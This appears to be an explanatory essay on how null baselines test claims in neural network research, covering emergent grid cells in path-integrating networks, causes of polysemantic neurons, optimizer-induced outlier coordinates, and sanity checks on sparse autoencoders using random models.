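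There is also evidence that animals use grid cells for path integration. In one experiment that Dorrell and Whittington cite, removing a type of receptor disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact. This doesn't show that other systems would develop grid cells if they learned the same task.

### Networks that developed grids

The usual experiment simulates an animal wandering around a square box 2.2 metres wide. A recurrent network, whose units feed back into one another and so carry information from one step to the next, receives the animal's velocity and is trained to output the animal's position. After training, the researchers make a rate map for each hidden unit (a unit between the input and the output) by dividing the floor into small squares and averaging the unit's activity in each one.

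Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, found grid-like rate maps, though the lattices were often square. Banino and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, reported hexagonal patterns that "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, obtained much more regular hexagons. One of their main findings was that recurrent networks "trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells". Together these studies suggested that brains have grid cells because path integration requires them.

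### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks to path-integrate. They varied the architecture, the units' response function, the optimizer, the loss, the random seed and the format in which the network reported its position. They concentrated on settings close to those that had already produced grids, which should have made grids easier to find.

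Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of grid-likeness. They report that most networks learned the task, but fewer than 10% of these had any possible grid cells.

Whether grid cells appeared depended mostly on the output format. A network can report its position as two coordinates, as a distance and a direction, or through several hundred output units. Each unit has its own preferred location and responds less as the animal moves away from it. Researchers often treat these units as stand-ins for place cells. Their response can be a Gaussian, a smooth bump that falls away to zero, or it can have a centre-surround shape, with a positive bump in the middle and a negative ring around it. Subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrow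 one produces this second shape, as does a variant called a difference of softmaxes, which scales the two bumps differently.

| Output format | Learned the task | Grid-like units |
|---|---|---|
| Two coordinates | Mostly | No |
| Distance and direction | Mostly | No |
| Gaussian bumps | Mostly | No |
| Difference of Gaussians | Mostly | Rarely |
| Difference of softmaxes, all one width | Mostly | Yes, depending on width and seed |
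| Difference of softmaxes, mixed widths and several bumps per unit | Yes | No |

The format in the last row is closest to real place cells, which vary in width and often fire in several places. Networks trained with it navigated as accurately as the ones that developed grids. Even with the format that favoured grids, nearly every network developed only one module, whose spacing depended on the bump width the programmer had chosen.

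### How an output format can contain a grid

The theory that explains this result comes from Sorscher and colleagues, who first presented it in 2019. In these networks each output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' activities. One can therefore ask which rate map would make a single hidden unit most useful for reproducing the outputs. Let P be a table of the desired activity of every output unit at every location, and let g be the hidden unit's rate map written as a column of numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The best g minimises

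‖P − ggᵀP‖²

This is the same as maximising gᵀΣg, where Σ = PPᵀ gives the similarity of the desired outputs at each pair of locations. If identical bumps cover the floor evenly, the similarity depends only on the displacement between the two locations. The best maps are then approximately waves, which look like parallel stripes across the floor. The most useful waves have the frequency that is strongest in the shape of a single bump.

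In a Gaussian bump the strongest frequency is zero, which corresponds to a flat map with no pattern. Now take a narrow bump of width σ₁ minus a wide one of width σ₂, with equal total volume, which is roughly what a difference of softmaxes gives. The strength of frequency k is proportional to

[exp(−σ₁²k²/2) − exp(−σ₂²k²/2)]²

At k = 0 the two terms cancel, and at high frequencies both vanish, so the peak lies in between. With widths of 12 and 24 cm, the strongest wave repeats about every 78 cm, and doubling both widths doubles that distance. If the two bumps have equal height instead of equal volume, the wide one has four times the volume, so the terms no longer cancel at zero and the flat map is again the strongest pattern. Accordingly, Schaeffer and colleagues found no grids when the bumps had equal heights.

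Waves of the best length can run in any direction, so they could combine into squares or irregular blotches. Sorscher and colleagues showed that when hidden units cannot have negative activity, the best combination is three waves at 120° to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice.

This derivation does not refer to movement. Sorscher and colleagues also trained a single-layer network that encodes position but never path-integrates. It too developed hexagonal grids when trained with centre-surround bumps and not allowed negative values. This comparison is close to a matched-training null for path integration, because the hexagons remain when the task is removed and the bumps are kept. Networks that do path-integrate usually lose the hexagons when the bumps are changed.

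### Scores that other patterns can pass

To compute a grid score, researchers shift a copy of a rate map over the original and record how well the two correlate at each displacement. For a grid, the resulting picture has six peaks around the centre. They then rotate the picture, which should match itself at 60° and 120° but not at 30°, 90° or 150°. A common formula, with c for the correlation at each angle, is

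score = (c₆₀ + c₁₂₀)/2 − (c₃₀ + c₉₀ + c₁₅₀)/3

Sorscher and colleagues instead use the smallest difference between a correlation that should be high and one that should be low. The smallest difference can never exceed the average, so the same threshold is stricter under their formula.

Both formulas test for six-fold symmetry, which a map can have without repeating. Suppose a unit fires at only three spots, at the corners of an equilateral triangle. There are six directions, 60° apart, in which the map can be shifted to move one spot onto another, so its autocorrelation has the same ring of six peaks as a grid's. Schaeffer and colleagues show a unit in a network with Gaussian outputs that scored high with triangular symmetry and no repeating pattern. Researchers who record from brains have used thresholds of about 0.3 to identify grid cells, and modellers have borrowed similar ones, but artificial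 units can score as high as 1.3 and look nothing like grid cells.

The score therefore needs a null distribution, the range of scores that maps without special structure would get. Both sides use smoothed noise. Sorscher and colleagues generate random maps of 40 × 40 pixels with no wave shorter than 16 pixels, so at most two and a half waves fit across a map. With so few bumps, some maps are nearly symmetrical by chance. The units that Banino and colleagues had reported as grid-like scored no higher than this noise. The noise should also match the units in other respects, so Schaeffer and colleagues set its negative values to zero when they compare it with units that cannot go negative.

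The null must also match the counting rule. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a network as having grid cells if even one unit passed the threshold. Suppose that one noise map in a thousand passes and that a network's units are independent. A network with 1,024 hidden units, as in most of their runs, would then have about a 64% chance of containing at least one pass. With 4,096 units, the number Sorscher and colleagues use, the chance would be about 98%. Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately chose a rule that favored the hypothesis they were attacking, which makes their low count more convincing. A researcher who used the same rule to argue that grids are common would need to compare the best unit in each network with the best of equally many noise maps.

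A loose standard may also explain some unexpected reports of grids. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (Li, Deng and Wang, 2020) reports grid-like behaviour even in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, and takes this as support for the view that grid coding is an effective representation. The finding could equally mean that such patterns form easily whatever the task. Either way, it makes grids weaker evidence that a network was trained to navigate.

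### The reply and the rejoinder

Under Sorscher and colleagues' theory, broad bumps without a negative surround should produce square grids, while centre-surround bumps should produce irregular patterns, or hexagonal ones if activity cannot go negative. The team argued in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that most of the 11,000 networks lacked grids because they did not meet the conditions for them. According to their opponents, the team read the critique as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning. The team also argued that grids persist as bump width varies from 11 to 13 cm, and that Gaussian bumps can produce lattices under the right settings.

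In their rejoinder, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that they objected to the earlier papers crediting path integration with a pattern that the output format had supplied. The headline findings quoted above do leave out the centre-surround bumps, although the short summary printed beside them calls the bumps essential.

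The rejoinder also reported new experiments. The code that produced lattices from Gaussian bumps used a different architecture and 50% dropout, which randomly switches off about half the units at each training step. Without dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network navigated just as well. Networks with centre-surround bumps and no negative activity developed square lattices alongside hexagonal ones, which the theory did not predict. Schaeffer and colleagues had originally said that a bump width of 12 cm works well but 11 and 13 cm do not. They repeated their sweep of widths from 8 to 20 cm with larger networks and again found that grids depended heavily on the width. Both sides' results could be right if grids survive small changes in width but not large ones, but then the original statement about 11 and 13 cm was too strong.

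Both sides make substantial concessions. Sorscher and colleagues accept that grid cells do not by themselves imply path integration, and cite a network without any movement signal as a counterexample. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced the hexagonal grids with the favourable output format, and do not object to building grids into a network, provided this is done openly. They also list path integration among the properties that might together be sufficient for grid cells, along with non-negative activity, high capacity, error correction and an even spread of information across cells.

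Sorscher and colleagues also found that their network's rate maps predicted recordings from the entorhinal cortex of rats almost as well as recordings from other rats did. But when they tried random maps that matched only the average and the correlations of the real recordings, these predicted the recordings about equally well, so a good fit to the brain doesn't show that the network and the brain share an objective.

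### What path integration does contribute

The strongest remaining argument for the task is that all the grids in a brain module point the same way. This alignment is better evidence for path integration than the hexagons are. Dorrell and Whittington report that models which only encode position produce hexagons in two orientations, 30° apart, but that the orientations line up when the same models must also path-integrate. This makes sense because alignment makes the code easy to update, although it also makes the code worse at distinguishing locations. Each grid repeats, so if two locations produce the same response in one cell of an aligned module, they also do so in every other cell.

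Many of the models keep rewarding the network for separating two locations whose codes are already easy to tell apart, which Dorrell and Whittington argue favours a single module. They know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge without being built in, one by their own group and one by Schaeffer and colleagues. Both stop rewarding separation once two locations are distinct enough. Schaeffer and colleagues, formerly critics, have thus produced some of the best evidence that path integration, combined with the right demands on the code, can lead to grids.

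Whether the standard networks use their grids to path-integrate is less clear. When Sorscher and colleagues removed the most grid-like units, navigation became much less accurate, while removing the least grid-like ones had little effect. But Dorrell and Whittington review two other studies in which units firing in parallel bands seemed to do the integrating, and a network could path-integrate without its grid units. A later analysis suggests that the network uses the bands to track movement along separate directions, then combines them into grids because the output format favours grids. Sorscher and colleagues measured accuracy at the output, so removing grid units may have damaged the network's position output more than its tracking. In the brain, by contrast, measured connections between grid cells fit a mechanism in which grid cells themselves do the integrating. Schaeffer, Khona and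 colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, also conclude that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

### Counting successes and structures separately

Dorrell and Whittington consider the sensitivity to settings interesting but not fatal, since the brain could use the settings that work. This is a fair defence of a model of the brain, which requires only one working set of settings. But the forward inference, which predicts structure from a task, requires knowing how often networks that learn the task develop the structure. One published network that navigates well and contains grid cells is compatible with a rate of 90% or of 1%.

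To tell whether grids are associated with success, researchers also need to count the networks that fail. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 networks learn a task and 81 of these develop grids, while 9 of the 100 that fail also develop them. The rate is 9% in both groups, so grids have no association with success, even though a researcher could show 81 networks that learned the task and developed grids.

An overall percentage can also mislead, because it depends on which settings the researchers chose to try. If Schaeffer and colleagues had devoted more of their runs to the difference of softmaxes, their figure would have been higher. Success rates for each setting, measured over many random seeds, are more informative. In a dense search of 1,086 runs with differences of Gaussians, the theory predicted grids in every run, but only one run outscored the difference of softmaxes. Two more runs with that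 run's settings but different seeds scored poorly. One success in three is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 91%, and even this estimate is biased upward, because the researchers singled out the setting for its one good result.

All the networks that learned the task encoded position, because they counted as successful only if one could read an accurate position from their outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues expect predictions about what information a network represents to hold up more often than predictions about its individual units. They suggest that any network that finds ripe apples in photographs will represent round red objects in some form, but that many arrangements of units could carry that information. The task determines what the network has to represent, but which arrangement it learns depends on the architecture, the output format and the course of training.

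## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. They make networks harder to interpret because the neuron's activation alone doesn't show which feature is present. There are two main explanations for them. One is that sharing neurons lowers the loss, so training favours it. The other is that the random starting weights happen to put two features on the same neuron, and nothing in training separates them.

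### Sharing neurons when space is short

The adaptive explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of them have to overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated it in small networks that squeeze a list of feature values x through a narrow layer and then try to rebuild it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

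Here W holds the weights, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, with two features and one neuron. Suppose each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. The network could use the neuron for the first feature and always report the second as absent, which gives an average squared error of p. Or the features could share the neuron with opposite signs, so that a positive activation indicates the first and a negative activation the second. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, so the average squared error is 2p². At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without it. Sharing increases the error if p is above one half.

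Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence on rarity in larger networks. With 20 features and five dimensions, networks trained on features that were usually present represented only the five most important. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them by letting them overlap, beginning with the less important ones. Overlap never reduces the loss in networks without the ReLU.

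Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treated this as a budgeting problem. Each feature takes up between zero and one dimension, and the loss is lowest when a little more space would be equally valuable to every feature that shares. In their model, a feature of importance v shares if

2c/(k − 1) < v < c

where c is a cut-off set by the total space available and k is the kurtosis, which is high for quantities that are usually near zero and occasionally large. More important features get a dimension each, and less important ones get nothing. A feature that is absent 95% of the time, and otherwise equals plus or minus some fixed amount, has k = 20. Features like this share if their importance is between about a tenth of c and c. If k is 3 or less, no features share.

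### Chance collisions when neurons are plentiful

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, showed that polysemantic neurons can also appear in a network with room to spare. The team's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, sets out the mechanism in a toy model with at least as many neurons as features. Training presents one feature at a time and includes an L1 penalty, a charge on the total size of the activations, which favours using few neurons. If Wᵢ lists the weights that connect feature i to each neuron, the loss for that feature is

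(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is smallest when the network reproduces the feature at full strength. The second is the interference from features with similar weights, and the third is the penalty.

At the start, every feature has a small random weight on every neuron, and one of these happens to be the largest. The first term enlarges each weight in proportion to its size, whereas the penalty shrinks all of them by the same amount. Leaving out interference and a constant factor, the size of a weight w changes at the rate

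(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)|w| − λ

If ‖Wᵢ‖² is 0.9 and λ is 0.01, a weight of 0.15 grows at a rate of 0.005 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at the same rate. The break-even size is 0.1. It rises as ‖Wᵢ‖² approaches 1, so more weights fall below it and shrink until only one is left, most likely the largest at the start.

Suppose two features have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature activates the other's output. This interference shrinks both weights, and at least one drops to zero. If the signs are opposite, Wᵢ · Wⱼ is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. The loss is then exactly what it would be if each feature had its own neuron. So although the objective rewards using few neurons per feature, its gradient does not push these two features onto separate neurons.

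Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons' activity can have the same effect as the penalty. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* suggests that this is because noise does no harm in a ReLU neuron that is firmly off, so training with noise favours neurons that are off for most inputs and strongly on for the rest.

A reader of the preliminary report objected that the result probably depends on never showing the network two features at once. If both features on a shared neuron are present, they cancel, so sharing hurts performance and training might undo it. The team replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that the effect of co-occurrence needed measuring. The objection is a good one, but training won't necessarily undo the sharing. By the time the cancellation matters, the penalty may be holding the features' other weights at zero, and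 the team notes that a network can get stuck in such a state even when a better one exists.

### How many collisions to expect

The expected number of collisions is easy to calculate. Take any two features. Whichever neuron has the first feature's largest starting weight, the second feature's largest weight is equally likely to be on any of the m neurons, so the two coincide with probability 1/m. With n features there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives

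expected collisions = n(n − 1)/(2m)

For 100 features and 1,000 neurons, the formula gives 4,950/1,000, or about 5 pairs, even though the network has ten neurons for every feature. About half of these pairs have opposite signs and survive training, so the finished network should have two or three shared neurons. The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts about 64 shared neurons in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest, and the results followed it fairly closely.

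Suppose a researcher examines a trained network with 1,000 neurons and finds that 5 pairs among 100 known features share a neuron. If those 100 are all the features the network has, it isn't short of space, and superposition predicts no sharing. By chance, about one network in ten would have five or more surviving pairs, or about half of networks if same-sign pairs also survive. The likelihood ratio therefore strongly favours chance, but only if the list of features is complete. If the network also represented 9,900 features that the researcher didn't know about, and each of the 10,000 occupied one neuron at random, about 5 pairs among the known 100 would still coincide, but the network would be short of space.

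Finding 50 pairs would rule out chance collisions of this kind, since even 11 would be unusual. It would not establish superposition, which still predicts no pairs if the list is complete. The paired features might be related in the data, or each feature might be spread over several neurons. If every feature used three random neurons instead of one, about 44 pairs would share at least one neuron.

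### Separating the explanations

Inspecting a shared neuron is unlikely to show which explanation applies, because opposite signs are both the best way to fit two rare features into one neuron and what allows a chance collision to survive. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether the finished weights are ever enough to distinguish the two explanations. Both could also apply in the same network.

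The clearest sign of superposition is recovering more features than the layer has dimensions, because some of the features' directions must then overlap. For superposition, Shi and colleagues require both that the directions overlap and that a single decoder can read each feature back to a stated accuracy. They look for overlap between directions because a neuron can respond to several features even when those features don't overlap. For example, if two features lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

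This test works well in toy models, where the researcher chose the features. In a language model the features aren't known in advance, so researchers estimate them with tools such as sparse autoencoders. They choose the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, so the number of entries isn't a count of the network's features. Shi and colleagues also grade claims about a feature on six levels, from "some decoder can detect it" to "it explains behaviour that the account was not fitted to". These levels cover whether the network encodes and uses a feature, but not why the feature formed.

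Varying a network's width tests more directly why its neurons respond to unrelated features. For 100 features, chance collisions should leave about 25 shared neurons in a network of 100 neurons, 12 in a network of 200 and two or three in a network of 1,000. If neurons were shared only for lack of space, none of these networks should have any. But it is hard to make a real network wide enough for this test. Elhage and colleagues found that when features far outnumber dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network represents. A language model could therefore double in width and remain just as polysemantic, as superposition predicts.

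Retraining with a different random seed tests whether the same pairs of features share neurons again. If the sharing is due to chance, the pairs should differ each time. Superposition can also produce different pairs if many features are equally important and equally rare, so pairs that change are weak evidence either way. Pairs that recur are evidence against chance. Gong, Lai and colleagues report in *Signal in the Noise* that polysemantic structure in large language models carries over between architectures and training regimes, and conclude that it is not random. This makes the starting weights an unlikely main cause in those models. But the models may have learned from similar text, so the shared structure could reflect associations in the data even if the objective did not reward features for sharing neurons.

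### One word with two meanings

Some neurons that appear polysemantic may be detecting a single word with several meanings rather than combining unrelated features. For example, a neuron that is active for both a bank that lends money and the bank of a river might be detecting the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this by comparing pairs of sentences that shared a target word, its meaning, both or neither. They used 407 words with several meanings and nine language models, ranging from 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In every model, the same word with different meanings activated more similar sets of neurons than different words with the same meaning did.

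When Ait Hou and Hwa applied standard polysemanticity scores, about 57% of the input pairs that activated the flagged neurons shared a word form. The test set consists of words with several meanings, which makes the scores look worse than they are, and Ait Hou and Hwa say that the figure is not a general rate of inflation. Their correction reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and an average of 10.4% across its layers. They regard this as a lower bound because the correction considers only the 50 strongest word detectors for each word.

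They also found that between 18% and 36% of the sparse-autoencoder features active for these words did not distinguish their meanings. Ait Hou and Hwa interpret such features as encoding word form, but their main example does not fit this interpretation well. It responds to 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature this broad will fail to distinguish the meanings of "bank", but it doesn't specifically detect the word either. The study does show that the number of polysemantic neurons depends on what counts as a single feature, so we have to decide that before comparing the number with the collision formula.

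### Coordinates favoured by the optimizer

The optimizer can also produce structure that looks meaningful. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer uses adjustable linear maps to read from and add to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the maps to match would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so no single coordinate should be special, but in practice a few have values up to 20 times larger than any other.

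Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of these large values in a model with 200 million parameters. They ruled out the layers' normalisation step and found strong evidence against rounding errors. When they trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, the large values disappeared from the stream and the models performed just as well. They tentatively attributed the values to Adam, a popular optimizer that scales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Adam therefore treats the coordinates separately, whereas plain gradient descent works the same way in any rotated set of axes.

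In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with gradient descent. With Adam, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, where 3 is the value expected if no coordinate is special) rose above 100. With gradient descent it stayed near zero, although reaching the same loss took about 16 times as many steps. This comparison reverses a matched-training null by keeping the objective and removing the suspected incidental cause, and the structure did not appear without that cause.

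*From Attention to Activation* (2024) confirmed the diagnosis with a version of Adam that works in rotated coordinates, which nearly eliminated the large values. It also attributes them to optimizers that only average recent gradients. That seems too broad, because Caples and Neuhaus's gradient descent included momentum, which is a form of such averaging, and produced no large values. *S2D* (2026) adds that the extreme sizes are mostly artefacts of optimization, but that the main directions in the weights still carry meaningful information. A researcher could therefore be right that one of these directions encodes something but wrong to treat its size as a sign of how much the objective rewarded it.

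## Interpretable features in networks that were never trained

Because single neurons often respond to unrelated things, many researchers now look for features in combinations of neurons. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which can extract tens of thousands of features from one layer of a language model. Many of these features get labels that make sense to people, such as "legal terminology", and auditors search them for signs of hidden objectives. But SAEs also find features with good labels in language models whose weights are random, so a good label does not show that a model learned the feature because it helped predict text.

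### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It turns the activations of one layer, x, into a much longer list z whose entries are nearly all zero, and then rebuilds x from z:

z = f(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The encoder E and the decoder D are tables of weights, b and c are offsets, and f sets most entries to zero, for instance by keeping only the 32 largest. Each entry of z is one feature in the SAE's dictionary. The encoder determines when a feature is active. The matching column of D is the direction that the feature adds to the rebuilt activations. Training minimises

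‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The second term penalizes activity, and designs with a fixed limit on active features can omit it. Researchers usually measure success by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. If the network stores its features in superposition, researchers hope that the SAE will find the features' overlapping directions.

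Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so researchers use a language model. The model is given passages in which a feature is most active and writes a short description of the feature. To score the description, a language model uses that description to predict where the feature is active. In one common test, called fuzzing, the model is given passages with certain tokens (words or parts of words) marked and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

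A high score means the label predicts when the feature is active. This supports an encoding claim, but the test doesn't involve the network's output or training history.

### Pythia models with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream at many layers and scored 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE. They did this for five versions of each model:

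- the trained model
- the model at step 0, with its original starting weights
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input) and the output weights left in place
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random embedding every time a token occurs

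In the noise control, the network receives a different input each time the word "cat" appears, so no feature can respond to the word consistently. Heap and colleagues expected the control's labels to score at chance, and in the largest model they nearly did. The curves for the trained and randomised versions of that model overlapped. At the other sizes, the randomised models were broadly closer to the trained model than to the noise control, both in label scores and in how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations. The gap between the trained and randomised models was wider at the smallest sizes.

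The models with matched random weights resembled the trained model more closely than the step-0 model did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because the size of the weights in each layer affects how activations grow through the network. If so, the matched models are not purely untrained, since the scale of their weights comes from training, and the step-0 model is the cleaner null.

The team then used entropy to measure how many different tokens activate each feature. The entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over tokens, where p is the share of the feature's total activity that falls on a given token. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose with depth. In randomised models, it was usually lower, and the features did not become more complex in later layers. For example, one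 feature at layer 20 of a fully randomised model responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The labelling model described it as nouns for people or bodies that possess or have authority over something, which is much more abstract than what the feature detects.

High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy, with features active on many unrelated tokens. The trained models differed in having some features that responded to many different tokens and still had labels that predicted their activity. In the random models, features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse labels. Reporting only the average label score hides this difference.

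### Why random layers leave readable features

Heap and colleagues propose two causes and leave open which matters more. One is that the input already has sparse structure and random layers preserve it. Suppose the activations are a sum of a few feature directions, x = Fz + noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WF)z + W(noise)

The same sparse list z now multiplies a new set of directions, WF, so an SAE can look for z much as before. Real layers also contain non-linear steps, but in a toy example the structure survived them. This explanation fits language well because a token has the same embedding wherever it occurs, even if that embedding is random. Token identity is therefore about as sparse as a feature can be, and an untrained network preserves it.

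The other possible cause is that random layers make activations sparser. When the team passed word vectors or Gaussian noise through a random two-layer network, SAEs could rebuild the output with sparser activity than they needed to rebuild the input at the same accuracy. But sparseness alone is unlikely to explain the label scores, because a feature can be active rarely and still respond to nothing that a label could describe.

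Two earlier studies that Heap and colleagues discuss found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues (2023) found that label scores separated trained one-layer transformers from random ones, which fits the wider gap in the smallest Pythia models. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare as most words are. A fork also depends on where several pieces stand, so no single input token reveals it. The untrained null seems hardest to beat for properties that are easy to read off the input, and a feature that merely tracks a word should have to beat it before anyone attributes the feature to training.

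### Randomising the tool

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. Their main tests used Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google whose layers pass along 2,304 numbers per token, and dictionaries of 73,728 features. They froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but only while its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

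The table shows results for one SAE design at layer 12. The probing test picks the single feature that best separates two groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews, and measures how accurately it classifies them. In the editing test, researchers replace some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but keeps its answer for the language as French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at leaving other facts unchanged.

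| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder soft-frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on label accuracy (0.87 in the paper's abstract), against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs. This is too strong, because they highlight figures from different baselines, 0.69 on probing from the frozen decoder and 0.73 on editing from the soft-frozen one. In their significance tests across several layers and models, the trained SAE was better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing and all 30 on explained variance.

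The soft-frozen directions are also not fully random, because training can still move them substantially toward useful features. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any soft-frozen direction being able to match a given feature exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. But a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature perpendicular to that point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is about thirty times the typical magnitude for two random directions in 2,304 dimensions, which is about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity to 0.31, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68, and that result is harder to attribute to learning.

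With a fully frozen decoder, the editing score was 0.55. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because it would never change the target fact but would always leave the others alone. Fully random directions therefore achieved about a quarter of the trained SAE's improvement over doing nothing.

The label scores also call for caution because they depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Restricting the decoder therefore barely affects what the test measures. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant comparison, and only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 in that case. Dictionary size may explain the probing results. Among tens of thousands of random features, some will separate positive from negative reviews by chance, and the test picks the best one.

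The synthetic experiment is stronger evidence that an SAE can score well and still fail, because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated data in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real models. They tested four SAE designs, each with a dictionary of the correct size. All four reached an explained variance of 0.71, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were nearly all among the most frequent. The most common tenth of features accounts for about 63% of all activity in this set-up, so an SAE can rebuild most of the data while missing nearly all the rare features.

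When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three designs recovered almost none, so the data contained enough information to find the features. TopK's advantage did not carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) offers an intermediate test, using a small language model built so that its neurons specialise and can serve as known features. SAEs recovered these features less well than did transcoders, which learn to reproduce a layer's output from its input.

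Heap and colleagues randomised the network, which bears on whether training gave it its features, while Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE to check whether it finds the features that the network has. An SAE might score well while missing most of what a network learned, even if the network learned exactly what its objective rewarded. Poor results for SAEs therefore weaken the encoding claim that a certain direction represents a certain concept, but they don't show where the network's real features came from.

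Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds also learn different features. A result from Korznikov and colleagues may help explain why. One of their SAEs reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of its training, against 0.86 at the end, although most of its directions had hardly moved from their random starting points. If small adjustments to a random dictionary achieve most of the reconstruction, different starting points will lead to different dictionaries. A feature found by one SAE is therefore weak evidence until other SAEs find it too. It isn't necessarily an artefact, because a network may have more real features than any one dictionary can hold.

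### Categories made of random words

Researchers can also randomise the concepts while keeping the network and the tool the same. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) reported that in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models, the members of a category, such as mammal, bird and fish, lie at the corners of a polytope (a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron). They also reported that levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, so the step from "animal" to "bird" is at right angles to the direction for "animal". They tested this on more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning.

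In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with random concepts and found the same geometry. Even concepts with opposite meanings showed the perpendicular pattern. They trace this to whitening, an early step that rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this makes almost everything nearly perpendicular to everything else.

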